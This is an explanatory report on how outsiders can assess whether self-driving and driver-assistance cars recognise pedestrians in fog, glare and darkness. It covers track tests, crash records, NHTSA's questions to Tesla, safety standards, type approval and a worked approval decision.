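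The same arithmetic applies to pausing service on a forecast as to an alert in the car. Suppose streets in a city flood on 4 days a year, and the operator's rule is to pause service on a forecast that precedes 90% of those days and 5% of the others. Service would then stop on about 22 days a year, and streets would flood on fewer than four of them. The operator would lose fares. Passengers would lose the service, and some would make the same journey through the storm in a car driven by a person, who may also have trouble seeing. In November the extra risk was probably smaller, because the mayor had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel.

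A taxi operator can apply a restriction quickly. Waymo owns its cars and changed all of them on the day of the April incident. A company that sells cars can disable an assistance function remotely, but the owner can still drive into the fog without it. If the function switches off inside a fog bank, the driver has to take over when visibility is poor. Restrictions for private cars therefore need to take effect before the journey or well before the car reaches the fog, which again depends on forecasts and an early alert.

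Keeping cars in the depot during storms also slows down the permanent solution. Those cars record no floods, so Waymo collects fewer of the encounters it needs to improve the software and test the changes. Waymo could send out cars with trained drivers to record the weather while the passenger service is paused. Otherwise the restriction may last longer than necessary, because Waymo would lack the evidence to lift it.

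## What outsiders can learn from track tests and crash records

An outside assessor who has only a finished car can stage encounters on a track and measure how the car responds, or study records of crashes on public roads. The main track tests include hardly any fog or glare, and crash records rarely include the miles driven in such conditions.

### How a track test works

Most independent tests of pedestrian recognition measure automatic emergency braking, which stops or slows the car when it calculates that it is about to hit something. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, uses robots to steer the car and hold its speed. A moving platform carries a dummy across the road, timed so that it would meet a chosen point on the car's front if the car didn't brake. Instruments record the positions of the car and dummy to within 3 cm. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal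 Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets car speeds of 10 to 60 km/h for day and night tests with crossing pedestrians, and bases the score on the car's speed when it hits the dummy.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by car insurers, has a similar procedure, described in its *Front crash prevention*. An adult dummy crosses in the dark in front of cars travelling at 12 and 25 mph, and another stands in the lane with its back to cars approaching at 25 and 37 mph. A child dummy runs out from behind parked cars in daylight. Testers make three runs at each speed and do the night runs with both low and high beams.

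### Why a run judges the whole car

In a track test, a car may hit the dummy because the classifier missed it, the software braked too late, or the brakes were weak. The car may also stop in time even though the classifier missed the dummy, if radar detected it. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, mounted a production camera and a production radar on a test car and recorded what each detected on the track. At night the camera detected targets much less often and judged their distance less accurately, while the radar was hardly affected. A good night result for a car with both sensors may therefore reveal little about its camera.

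IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* points out that ratings for camera systems apply only to cars with the headlights used in the test.

An assessor can learn more about recognition by changing one thing at a time. If a car stops for a dummy in black but not for the same dummy in different clothes, at the same speed and in the same light, the brakes did not cause the failure.

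### Night tests and reflective clothing

In the first IIHS night tests, in 2022, testers made five runs at each speed on dry pavement, according to FenderBender's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*. The surrounding light was below one lux, about what a full moon gives. Only one model, the Nissan Pathfinder, avoided the dummy in both scenarios at every speed with both high and low beams. Cars have improved since. In tests by the American Automobile Association (AAA), night-time avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*.

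Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested whether brighter streets and clothes help cars brake automatically for pedestrians at night, in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. They drove three small SUVs, a Honda, a Mazda and a Subaru, at 40 km/h towards a dummy on a pedestrian crossing. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Strips placed there help human drivers recognise a person by how the limbs move. The researchers made up to three runs for each combination of clothing, street lighting and direction of crossing, 167 runs in all.

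The Subaru hit the dummy in 2% of its runs, the Honda in 84% and the Mazda in 88%. The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the dummy with reflective strips, and the Honda did not slow for the reflective jacket either. The table shows how much the Mazda slowed before impact, on average, with its low beams on.

| Clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
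| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The jacket helped on the dark road, but under the brightest lighting the Mazda slowed more for plain black clothing. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may break up the human outline that the software expects. If so, the weakness is learned rather than caused by too little light, because the strips send more light to the camera. Road workers and emergency crews wear similar strips, although usually on bright fabric, which the study did not test. AAA also found that high-visibility clothing improved avoidance in some cases and led to a complete loss of detection in others.

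Three car models are too few to represent cars in general. Neither the IIHS rating nor the clothing study covers fog, rain, snow or low sun.

### Simulated rain and the Dongchedi tests

In 2021, AAA tested cars with automatic braking in simulated moderate to heavy rain. The cars hit a stopped vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph, according to The Apopka Voice's *Rained out vehicle safety systems struggle to see in bad weather*. AAA then warned drivers not to over-rely on these systems in bad weather (Maile and Simmons, 2021, *Don't rely on safety systems in cars during bad weather*). The numbers are now mainly of historical interest, since cameras and software have changed, and a stopped car is a larger target than a pedestrian.

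In July 2025 the Chinese car website Dongchedi, working with the state broadcaster CCTV, tested driver-assistance systems in 15 accident scenarios staged with mannequins and mock vehicles (ChinaEVHome, *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate*, 2025). For the highway part, it closed a real highway and tested 36 cars (Electrek, *Chinese real-world self-driving test*, 2025) in six scenarios (Electrek, *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*). For the city part, it ran 26 cars once through each of nine scenarios, for a total of 234 runs (Davidson, *Huge Chinese self-driving test puts 26 cars including Teslas through 234 simulations*, 2025).

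The average pass rate in Dongchedi's assisted-driving tests was 35.74%, according to Bridging News. At a night-time roadworks scene with trucks, 47% of the cars avoided danger, and 58% stopped for a child who ran into the road. Teslas did best on the highway, passing five of the six scenarios, while fifteen models failed all six. After complaints, Dongchedi said that people had misused its videos to spread false claims, and stressed that no car had passed every test, according to KrASIA's *Dongchedi defends assisted driving tests*.

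The tests were valuable because they showed common failures in realistic traffic, but they are a poor basis for ranking cars. In the city, Tesla's Model X passed eight of nine scenarios and its Model 3 passed five. If the two cars were equally good and each result were partly due to chance, a gap at least this large would occur about 29% of the time. The scenarios also varied the obstacle rather than the weather, so they provide no evidence about fog, heavy rain or glare.

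### What Euro NCAP tests and what it takes on trust

Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol treats lighting and weather in the most detail, but it assesses most of these conditions from documents rather than on the track. Track tests require a dry road, no rain or snow, and visibility above 1 km. In the haziest air allowed, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 86% of their contrast. Testers may not drive towards or away from the sun in direct sunlight. These rules make results repeatable between laboratories, but they exclude nearly every condition that makes a camera fail, apart from darkness.

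Euro NCAP has added "robustness layers", variations on its standard scenarios, to cover more of real driving. The 13 layers include darkness, sun glare, headlamp glare, and adverse weather, which covers rain, fog, and dirt, ice or moisture on the sensor. Laboratories routinely test the layers that vary how the driver or the target moves. They may test darkness and headlamp glare if Euro NCAP asks. For weather and sun glare, Euro NCAP relies on evidence from the manufacturer.

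Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) requires the maker to supply at least three video clips for each type of road user, each 3 to 5 seconds long, showing the system classifying that road user in adverse weather, but all the clips could show rain. A table for the maker's road data has rows for night driving and for wet and snowy roads, but none for fog. Makers may also leave out figures they consider commercially sensitive. Euro NCAP wants to know whether the maker made a reasonable effort to validate the function, and sets no required detection rate.

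The maker must show that the function remains available in bad weather, though it may work less well. This requirement is sensible for emergency braking because a weak system may still prevent some collisions. But nobody can tell from a clip of a pedestrian correctly labelled in fog how many others the system missed.

In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues acknowledge that the programme is "not fully independent" for these layers and call the arrangement transitional. They also note that the robustness layers together make up only about 10% of the score, so a car can get a moderate to good rating with little robustness. Buyers therefore can't assume from a high rating that anyone outside the carmaker has tested the car in fog.

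### How little a few passes prove

The zero-failure formula can be used to calculate which collision rates a short run of successes rules out. The last column gives the highest rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, if the car never hits the dummy.

| Test | Runs | Collision rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Dongchedi, one scenario | 1 | 95% |
| IIHS, one speed and beam setting | 3 | 63% |
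| IIHS in 2022, one speed and beam setting | 5 | 45% |
| Euro NCAP, all standard and extended night pedestrian checks | 20 | 14% |

Even these figures are too favorable, because repeated runs at the same dummy are not independent. The last row also combines four scenarios at different speeds, so it might not reveal that a car always fails in one rare arrangement.

Retests protect good cars from unlucky results, but they also help mediocre cars pass, which weakens the evidence further. When a car does worse than its maker predicted in a Euro NCAP check, the maker may pay for two more runs, and the car passes the check if both succeed. A car that fails one run in five would pass three checks 51% of the time without retests and 80% of the time with them.

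Failures are more informative than passes. A car that fails to slow for a pedestrian in all three runs of a test almost certainly has a serious problem in that situation. Track tests are therefore better at finding weaknesses than at showing that a miss rate is low. An assessor with a limited budget should try many different conditions a few times each, then repeat the ones where the car performs poorly.

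Low sun is a promising condition to test first because a tester needs only a clear evening, a dummy and a track that points the right way. The light changes within minutes, so it is hard to compare cars exactly, but if a car drives into the dummy without slowing, the test has still found a fault.

### Tuning to a published test

Once a carmaker knows which dummy, speeds and lighting a test uses, its engineers can adjust the software until the car passes. This may save lives if the test resembles real crashes, but it can also produce a system that works mainly in the test.

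IIHS had this problem with its original test of braking for other vehicles, at 12 and 25 mph. Carrier Management (2024) reports that every car tested was getting the top rating by the end of 2022, yet further research found that the systems were less effective at preventing crashes with motorcycles and larger trucks than with cars. IIHS replaced the test with a harder one at 31, 37 and 43 mph. Makers responded quickly, and 22 of the latest 30 vehicles earned one of the top two ratings, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025). Much of this improvement is probably real, because stopping from 43 mph requires earlier recognition and braking, but the rating doesn't measure how far it extends to situations outside the test.

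Test dummies may be poor stand-ins for real pedestrians. Test organisations use mannequins built to a common standard, and Kidd and Spivey warn that this may encourage software that recognises a narrow range of pedestrians. Testers can change a dummy's appearance, but Perez and colleagues point out that makers train their systems on real people, so a system that ignores the altered dummy might still recognise a person dressed the same way. A tester who sees such a failure should check it with several dummies before concluding that the car misses real pedestrians.

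Carmakers find it harder to tune a car to a test when the test varies without notice. In Euro NCAP's research, some cars that scored well in the basic test braked much less after small changes, such as adding a parked car or roadside traffic cones. Under the 2026 protocol, the maker predicts the result for every combination of speed and impact point. Euro NCAP then randomly picks a few combinations where the maker predicts some success, and the laboratory tests them, so a maker that prepares for only a few combinations risks being found out.

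Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) publishes the variations a laboratory may use, down to the diameter of a lamp post, so carmakers can still tune to the whole list. The list includes bins, bollards, parked bicycles and a stopped car with its headlamps on at night, but no rain, fog or low sun. An assessor who wants to surprise carmakers should keep some clothes, backgrounds and lighting arrangements secret until the test, and replace them afterwards. Later cars would then face a different test, which would make scores harder to compare.

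### Crash reports to the US regulator

Crash records cover real people and real weather. The main public source in the United States is NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order. It requires makers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Each report includes the place, time, lighting and weather.

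Crash reports can provide an early warning. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility began with four such reports and later covered nine crashes. NHTSA can demand a company's logs and video, but outsiders see only the published reports. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and Tesla has routinely done so. A published report may therefore show that a crash happened on a clear afternoon but not that the sun was directly ahead.

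Crash records are also more complete for some companies than for others. A company whose cars automatically send back data learns of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so its cars can look more dangerous. NHTSA also relaxed its crash-reporting rules in 2025, which makes later counts hard to compare with earlier ones.

The most serious gap in the reports is that they don't give the number of miles the cars drove, let alone the number in fog. Suppose 4 of a company's 400 reported crashes happened in fog. If 1% of its miles were in fog, its cars crashed no more often per mile there than elsewhere, but if only 0.01% were, they crashed about 100 times as often.

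### The dawn and dusk result

Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding tried to work around the missing mileage data in a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*. They compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. They used a matched case-control analysis, pairing each crash in the first group with human-driven crashes that were similar in chosen respects, then checking which other features differed between the two groups.

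Abdel-Aty and Ding found that automated driving systems did better than human drivers in most situations. However, the systems' odds of a crash were 1.98 times as high as human drivers' when turning and 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk. The researchers suggest that changing light and shadows may confuse the sensors. This is plausible, since a low sun causes glare.

Because the data contain only crashes, the second figure cannot show that self-driving cars are five times as likely to crash at dawn and dusk, although news reports often presented it that way. A simplified example, with invented figures and no matching, shows the problem.

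| | Crashes at dawn or dusk | Crashes at other times | Share of miles at dawn or dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Human | 40 | 960 | 4% |

The odds ratio is (20 ÷ 80) ÷ (40 ÷ 960) = 6, even though neither group crashed more often per mile at dawn or dusk than at other times. The ratio is high only because the automated cars did a larger share of their driving at those hours. Matching on location and other features can reduce this problem, but it cannot replace the missing mileage data.

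The two groups of crashes also came from different kinds of records. Operators of automated cars had to report even minor contact, while many small bumps between human drivers never reach the police. The data also come from the technology's early years, when many automated cars still had a safety driver who could take over.

Later work has used miles driven instead. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. This is much stronger evidence about overall safety, at least for Waymo. But the study groups crashes by type rather than lighting, so it can't confirm or refute the result for dawn and dusk. That result is still a good reason to test cars in low sun, though it doesn't measure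 the risk.

### Why safe miles in clear weather say little about fog

Suppose a driverless fleet covers 50 million miles and has 20 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 100. If 0.01% of those miles were in thick fog, the fleet drove 5,000 miles in it. At the average human crash rate, 5,000 miles would produce 0.01 injury crashes. If the fleet crashed at 100 times that rate in fog, it would be expected to have one injury crash there. Its total would rise from 20 to 21, and it would still look 79% safer than human drivers.

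The crash record is even less informative if the operator withdraws its cars when fog is forecast. The low crash rate then reflects both the cars and the withdrawal policy. It would no longer apply if the operator, or a private owner using the same software, drove in fog.

An outsider can sometimes estimate the missing mileage for a given condition. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city, and airports keep hourly records of visibility. Combining the two gives a rough number of miles driven in fog, if the cars drove about as much in a typical foggy hour as in a clear one. Service pauses break that assumption, so the assessor should also ask the operator for its mileage by condition and the dates and hours of every pause.

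## Examining the maker's evidence and deciding what to allow

Track tests and crash records leave most questions about fog and glare unanswered, so the answers have to come from the maker. The maker holds the fleet's recordings, the labels and the simulator, and it chooses which results to report. A regulator can sometimes use the law to obtain whatever the maker leaves out, but an insurer or a company buying a fleet can only ask for it, and decline to insure or buy the vehicles if the answer is poor.

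A maker can mislead an assessor with accurate figures by reporting only the favourable tests. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of pedestrians in fog, and the maker tests it on 20 foggy drives with 20 pedestrians each. It will recognise everyone on about seven of those drives by chance. If the maker reports only those seven, the assessor sees 140 encounters without a miss, which would seem to rule out miss rates above 2.1%.

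The maker's records also have gaps. According to a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office, Tesla's automatic reporting system receives no data when a crash destroys the car's communication equipment. Markey's office reports that lawmakers asked NHTSA in 2026 whether it had requested the data behind Tesla's claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer than human driving.

### What to ask for

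| Request | What it lets the assessor check |
|---|---|
| Encounters and misses in each condition bin, with dates and places | Whether the test was large and varied enough for the claimed miss rate |
| A log of every test the maker started, including abandoned ones | Whether the maker reported only the good results |
| Lists of the drives used for training, tuning and testing | Whether the classifier had already seen the test roads or the same foggy mornings |
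| Real and simulated results for matching encounters | Whether misses in simulation predict misses on the road |
| Known failures, including those that customers reported | Which conditions to exclude or test again |
| The rule for retesting after an update | Whether today's results will still apply next month |

The assessor should ask for counts instead of percentages. A success rate of "98% in adverse weather" could mean that the classifier recognized 49 out of 50 pedestrians, nearly all of them in light rain.

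The maker's labels also need checking. An assessor can draw 59 clips at random from the maker's foggy test drives and have people label them from scratch, using later frames in which the pedestrians are closer. If the maker's labels omit a pedestrian in at least 5% of the clips, the sample has at least a 95% chance of including one of those clips.

A good retesting rule applies to each lighting and weather condition separately. For example, the maker might test every new version on all its withheld recordings, and disable the system in fog if the new version misses more pedestrians there than the old one did, even if it misses fewer overall. The maker should also add new recordings each season, because engineers gradually fit the classifier to the old ones.

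### NHTSA's questions to Tesla

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests about FSD in poor visibility. Tesla has to supply the creation date, authors and edit history for every document, which helps investigators work out what the company knew and when.

One request is for the maximum distances at which the system can detect an object (notice that something is there) and classify it (work out what it is) in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Suppose Tesla answered that the system can classify objects up to 70 metres away in fog with 100 metres of visibility. On a dry road, a car that starts braking after one second needs 89 metres to stop from 65 mph, so an assessor could conclude that 65 mph is too fast for that fog. The car needs only 49 metres to stop from 45 mph, but the answer would not show that 45 mph is safe, because a system that can classify a van at 70 metres may recognise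 most pedestrians only at 30. The assessor also needs the distance by which the system has recognised, say, 99% of pedestrians.

If Tesla has no such measurements, NHTSA will accept comparable test data or, if it has none, an explanation of how performance should differ from that in clear conditions. An explanation without data would suggest that Tesla released FSD without measuring how far it can see in fog.

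NHTSA also asks which conditions of poor visibility the system cannot recognise. Tesla can list only those it has found, so the list will be incomplete, but an assessor can compare it with the nine crashes under investigation. If one crash happened in dust and dust is not on the list, Tesla should have tests showing that it has fixed the fault. Any listed conditions should be excluded from the operational design domain (ODD), and something other than the camera, such as a forecast, has to keep the car out of those conditions.

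For conditions that the monitor does recognise, NHTSA wants to know how long the system takes to recognise the fog after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue the alert and to disengage. An assessor can use these times directly in a stopping-distance calculation.

Tesla's internal documents often use "regressions" as a measure of performance. Programmers usually use the word for something that stopped working after a change. NHTSA asks Tesla for its definition, any earlier definitions and how it calculates the figures. If a new version fixes 50 failures in clear weather and introduces 10 in fog, the net count of failures falls by 40. With separate counts for each condition, an assessor would know which bins to retest. If Tesla changed the definition between versions, the count may fall without any improvement in performance.

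The request about the document titled "Radar Saves Us" covers the test records, the internal discussions and any effect on the design of the monitor. The most useful records would come from drives in fog or glare on which Tesla recorded both camera and radar data. An assessor could then count the vehicles and pedestrians that radar detected and the camera missed, which nobody outside Tesla has been able to do. If the records contain only an engineer's opinion, the assessor would learn that Tesla had been warned, but not how much safety it lost by removing radar. Another request covers tests in poor visibility from before and after Tesla removed radar.

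NHTSA asks about two updates, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It wants to know how many examples of fog, glare and dust their training and test data contain, and how many correct, false and missed detections each update produced. An assessor can calculate the sensitivity and false-alert rate from these counts, but would also need to know how many separate patches of fog the examples came from. NHTSA also wants ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe. Ten examples can expose only gross errors, because even if a quarter of the labels were wrong, there would be about a 6% chance that all ten were right.

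Tesla must also describe what it has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and what it gave up to do so. If false alerts fell while the system missed fog more often, that would mean Tesla had made its cars more comfortable but less safe.

The letter, which concerns a suspected defect in the monitor, has two large gaps. NHTSA asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and car model but not by weather, so it still could not calculate a crash rate for fog. It also does not ask what share of pedestrians FSD misses in each condition. An assessor would need both figures to decide whether to approve a classifier.

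To check Tesla's advertising against its evidence, NHTSA lists 15 public statements, including one by the company that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each matches what the system has demonstrated in tests or on the road. This is sensible when a maker describes its ODD loosely. An assessor can ask for the whiteout tests if Tesla stands by the statement, and drivers should be told if it doesn't.

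NHTSA asked all these questions after deployment. It sent its first request about poor visibility in November 2024, a year after the fatal crash. It asked for the records behind "Radar Saves Us" about five years after Tesla began removing radar, when millions of cars could already use FSD. NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer the questions about detection distances, unrecognisable conditions and the monitor's test data, and six more weeks to answer those about radar and regressions.

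### What a safety case should say about fog

A safety case turns such answers into an argument. Its main claim might be that a car is acceptably safe on town roads. A supporting claim might be that the car recognises at least 99% of pedestrians in time to stop from 30 mph, in fog with visibility of 50 to 100 metres. Tests and analyses support each claim.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020 by the US organisation UL, lists many hazards and design weaknesses that the maker has to address or justify setting aside. It also requires an independent assessment, and measurements in service that can reveal a mistaken assumption. Under ISO 21448, the maker is expected to search for triggering conditions, test the car in them and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and extends the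 safety argument to data. The maker has to specify what the training and test data should contain, look for gaps and keep the two separate. An assessor could cite it when asking why a classifier with fog in its ODD has almost no fog in its test data.

None of the three sets a maximum miss rate for fog, so the maker proposes its own limit and defends it. ISO's 2025 technical specification, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, makes risk acceptance criteria part of the safety strategy. An assessor should check that the maker fixed these criteria before it saw the results. Under guidance from the University of York, developers also define a strategy for minimizing risk outside the ODD, then demonstrate that the vehicle follows it.

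A long safety case can still contain almost no evidence for the claim that matters. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) proposes judging how well the evidence supports each claim before judging the whole. This suits rare conditions because many well-supported claims about clear weather do not make up for an unsupported one about fog.

### Self-certification and approval before sale

In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards if something seems wrong. Sidley notes that no federal regulation yet covers automated driving systems. Some states require permits, but federal law does not require a company to prove to NHTSA that its driverless car can recognise people in fog before the car goes on the road.

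The closest federal requirement is FMVSS 127, NHTSA's 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking. As issued, it requires new cars and light trucks to brake for pedestrians in daylight and darkness from September 2029. In the dark tests, ambient light is at most 0.2 lux, and the car has to avoid the pedestrian dummy on both low and high beams. The tests take place in clear, dry weather, so a car can pass without being tested in fog or rain. Carmakers challenged the rule in court in January 2025. NHTSA has also been revising its standards more widely, and Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports 14 final rules in one day in June 2026, all to remove obsolete text. An assessor should check the deadline and test conditions in the current regulations before relying on the 2024 version.

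Under type approval, the system in the European Union and many other countries, an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. The new UN rules on automated driving extend this to driverless systems, in two versions with different legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified members on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. To block it, 13 of the 62 members would have to object by the end of January 2027. That is unlikely, because more than half of them voted in June, all in favour, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports.

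The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. Members do not have to accept one another's approvals, and each decides how much of the regulation to write into its own law. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not adopt it.

When cars need approval before sale, an authority can ask the same questions as NHTSA early enough to keep a car off the road. The UN rules require makers to describe the weather and lighting in the ODD and to show that their simulations are credible, and authorities can demand demonstrations or further tests. But the rules contain no numerical limits. A car must "detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to driving, and the authority has to decide whether 40 encounters in fog are enough to show that it does. A strict authority might refuse a car that a lenient one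 approves, and under the 1958 agreement the lenient approval would let the maker sell the car in the other members' markets.

The UN rules also do not cover driver-assistance systems such as FSD (Supervised). Those fall under a separate UN regulation, under which the driver remains responsible for controlling the car, according to the text on EUR-Lex.

The EU has approved driverless vehicles since 2022, but only up to 1,500 registrations of each type a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* took a step towards lifting that cap for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. For these systems, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can add scenarios from the system's operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to operate in) to the standard list. A similar power over cars on public roads would let an authority require fog tests.

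Regulators are working on a second phase of the UN rules. According to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper from September 2026 lists requirements that the current text gives no way of assessing. Under a Dutch proposal, regulators would check how a company manages its artificial intelligence, without approving each updated model again. This would let makers fix faults sooner, but an update that improves average performance can worsen performance in fog, so an authority that accepts the proposal should still require a retest of every bin. Japan has raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which one network does everything from seeing to steering. Such a network may produce no separate label for a pedestrian, and an assessor would then have to judge recognition from how the car responds.

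### Four ways to depend less on the maker

An independent body could record encounters in fog, label the images and keep them secret. Makers would submit their classifiers and receive only the results, so engineers could not train on the images. The body would have to run the tests on its own computers, since a maker running the test would see the images. It would also have to limit the number of attempts. If a maker submits five versions, each with a miss rate of 1%, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets through 299 encounters without a miss is about 22%.

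Differences between cameras are a bigger obstacle, because a classifier built for one camera may do badly on images from another without being a bad classifier. The body could drive the maker's own car through fog and keep the camera recordings. It could reuse them to test later versions of the software, but not to test a new camera or another maker's car.

Shared collections of rare recordings would help small companies most. Ten makers with 30 fog encounters each would together have 300, just enough to rule out a miss rate of 1%, if each classifier could be tested on the others' images. Such a collection would be better for training than for final tests, because contributors may hold back encounters their classifiers handled badly, and anyone who can download the collection can train on it. Companies could more easily share descriptions of failures, such as headlights directly behind a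 cyclist in fog, for others to recreate on a track.

With supervised access, an assessor visits the maker and chooses what to run. The assessor might use weather records to pick foggy hours at random from the fleet's logs, have people label the clips, and watch the classifier process them. Confidential material stays in the building and the assessor leaves with counts. This is the best protection against selective reporting, because the maker no longer picks the drives. However, the assessor cannot test the classifier on drives that the cars never recorded. Access must also extend to suppliers, since the carmaker may have bought the classifier. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British paper on approving driving systems separately from vehicles mentions the risk that companies will withhold information.

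A staged release starts with a few vehicles or easy conditions and expands as evidence arrives. If 1,500 cars each drive 30,000 miles a year, with 0.2% of those miles in dense fog, they would have about 2,250 relevant encounters in fog a year and would reach 299 in about seven weeks of average weather. If the share is only 0.01%, reaching 299 would take more than two and a half years. The pedestrians in these encounters did not agree to take part, so a trained driver should supervise the car in fog until there is enough evidence.

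Reports from such a release can omit near misses with people or objects the car failed to detect. A European Commission presentation listed on GlobalAutoRegs presents tests of warning signs based on time and distance, using records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But a car cannot record its distance to a pedestrian it never detected. Such a near miss is reported only if another sensor detects it, or if a supervising driver or someone reviewing the video notices it, so a staged release should include a random sample of foggy clips for people to review.

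Supervised access is the most useful of the four for a first decision, and privately held recordings are the most useful for checking updates.

### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Carmakers have reasons to resist disclosure. When Tesla answered NHTSA's questions about poor visibility, it argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that publication would help competitors improve their vehicles and internal investigations. It also feared that people would use the information to smear its brand, and it asked for confidentiality "in perpetuity".

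The first argument has some force for source code, training methods and alert thresholds, but much less for test results. A rival who learns that a classifier missed 3 of 400 pedestrians in fog learns how good it is, but not how to build it. A company can also show material to an assessor without publishing it. Tesla mentions in its letter that it may already have shared some of the material with outside consultants under confidentiality agreements. Damage to a brand is a poor reason for secrecy when the damaging fact is that a car's vision system works poorly in fog. Permanent secrecy is hard to justify for software that the company replaces within months.

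Outsiders may currently see none of the maker's evidence. When NHTSA asked about Tesla's robotaxis in 2025, Tesla answered in meetings, and no public version of its response was available, according to Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025).

Tesla also argued that its entire submission should be protected because its answers contained a full vehicle identification number, which could identify a person. A simpler solution, set out in NHTSA's own instructions, is for the company to supply a public copy with the confidential parts blacked out. Video is harder to redact because it shows faces, number plates and homes, and blurring a face alters the image that the classifier has to recognise. Running the test on the original video at the maker's premises protects privacy without altering the images.

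A small company could need years to collect evidence that a large connected fleet can collect in days, so a rule that makes no allowance for this would favour the largest firms. Shared recordings and a smaller first release would reduce the burden on small companies, but lowering the standard of evidence would put pedestrians at greater risk.

### A worked decision

In this invented case, a company wants to run 1,000 driverless taxis on town roads at up to 30 mph, including in fog with visibility of 50 to 200 metres. The assessor requires a miss rate of at most 1% in every bin. In clear weather, the classifier has recognised all 3,000 pedestrians, which rules out miss rates above 0.1%. In real fog, it has recognised all 40 pedestrians. In simulated fog, it has missed 20 of 10,000, or 0.2%.

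The 40 real encounters rule out miss rates above about 7.2%, which leaves a wide range.

| True miss rate in fog | Chance of 40 encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 3% | 30% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 7.2% | 5% |

A classifier with three times the permitted miss rate would produce this record of no misses nearly a third of the time. The evidence is weaker still if the 40 encounters come from only two mornings. With a correlation of 0.05 within each morning, they are worth about 20 independent encounters, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises to nearly 14%. If only five of the encounters were in fog with visibility below 100 metres, they are too few to rule out a miss rate of 45% in such fog.

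Suppose each taxi drives 50,000 miles a year and has one relevant encounter in fog every 20,000 miles, and that 2% of misses cause a death. The fleet would have 2,500 such encounters a year. At a miss rate of 1%, it would miss 25 pedestrians a year and cause a death every two years on average. At 7.2%, it would miss 180 and cause between three and four deaths a year.

The simulated results, though encouraging, cannot fill this gap. The classifier missed nobody in the 40 real encounters, so the assessor cannot check whether simulated misses happen to the same pedestrians as real ones. Under the conservative Bayesian method, 40 encounters without a miss are enough only for an assessor who was already 93% sure that the miss rate was no more than 0.1%. A simulator that nobody has compared with real failures does not justify that much confidence. The maker could improve the comparison by thickening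 the fog, both on a track and in simulation, until the classifier starts to fail. If it fails at about the same visibility in both, the simulated 0.2% deserves more trust.

On this evidence, the assessor should approve the taxis for clear weather and exclude fog with a visibility below 200 metres. If dense fog makes up 0.2% of driving, the company loses little more than 0.2% of its driving, or about 3% if it withdraws its cars whenever fog is forecast. In a city with less fog, both the danger and the amount of driving lost are smaller.

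The restriction works only if the cars stay out of fog, so the maker also needs evidence that the monitor detects it. Suppose the monitor has detected 59 separate patches of fog without a miss, which rules out a failure rate above 5%. If its failures are unrelated to the classifier's, at most 0.36% of encounters in fog would end in a missed pedestrian and no alert. But both use the same camera, and if they always fail together, the figure could be as high as 5%. If withdrawing the cars when fog is forecast keeps them out of 90% of it, and the remaining fog is no harder to detect, the worst case falls to 0.5%, half the limit. The assessor should therefore require both the monitor and withdrawal when fog is forecast as conditions of approval.

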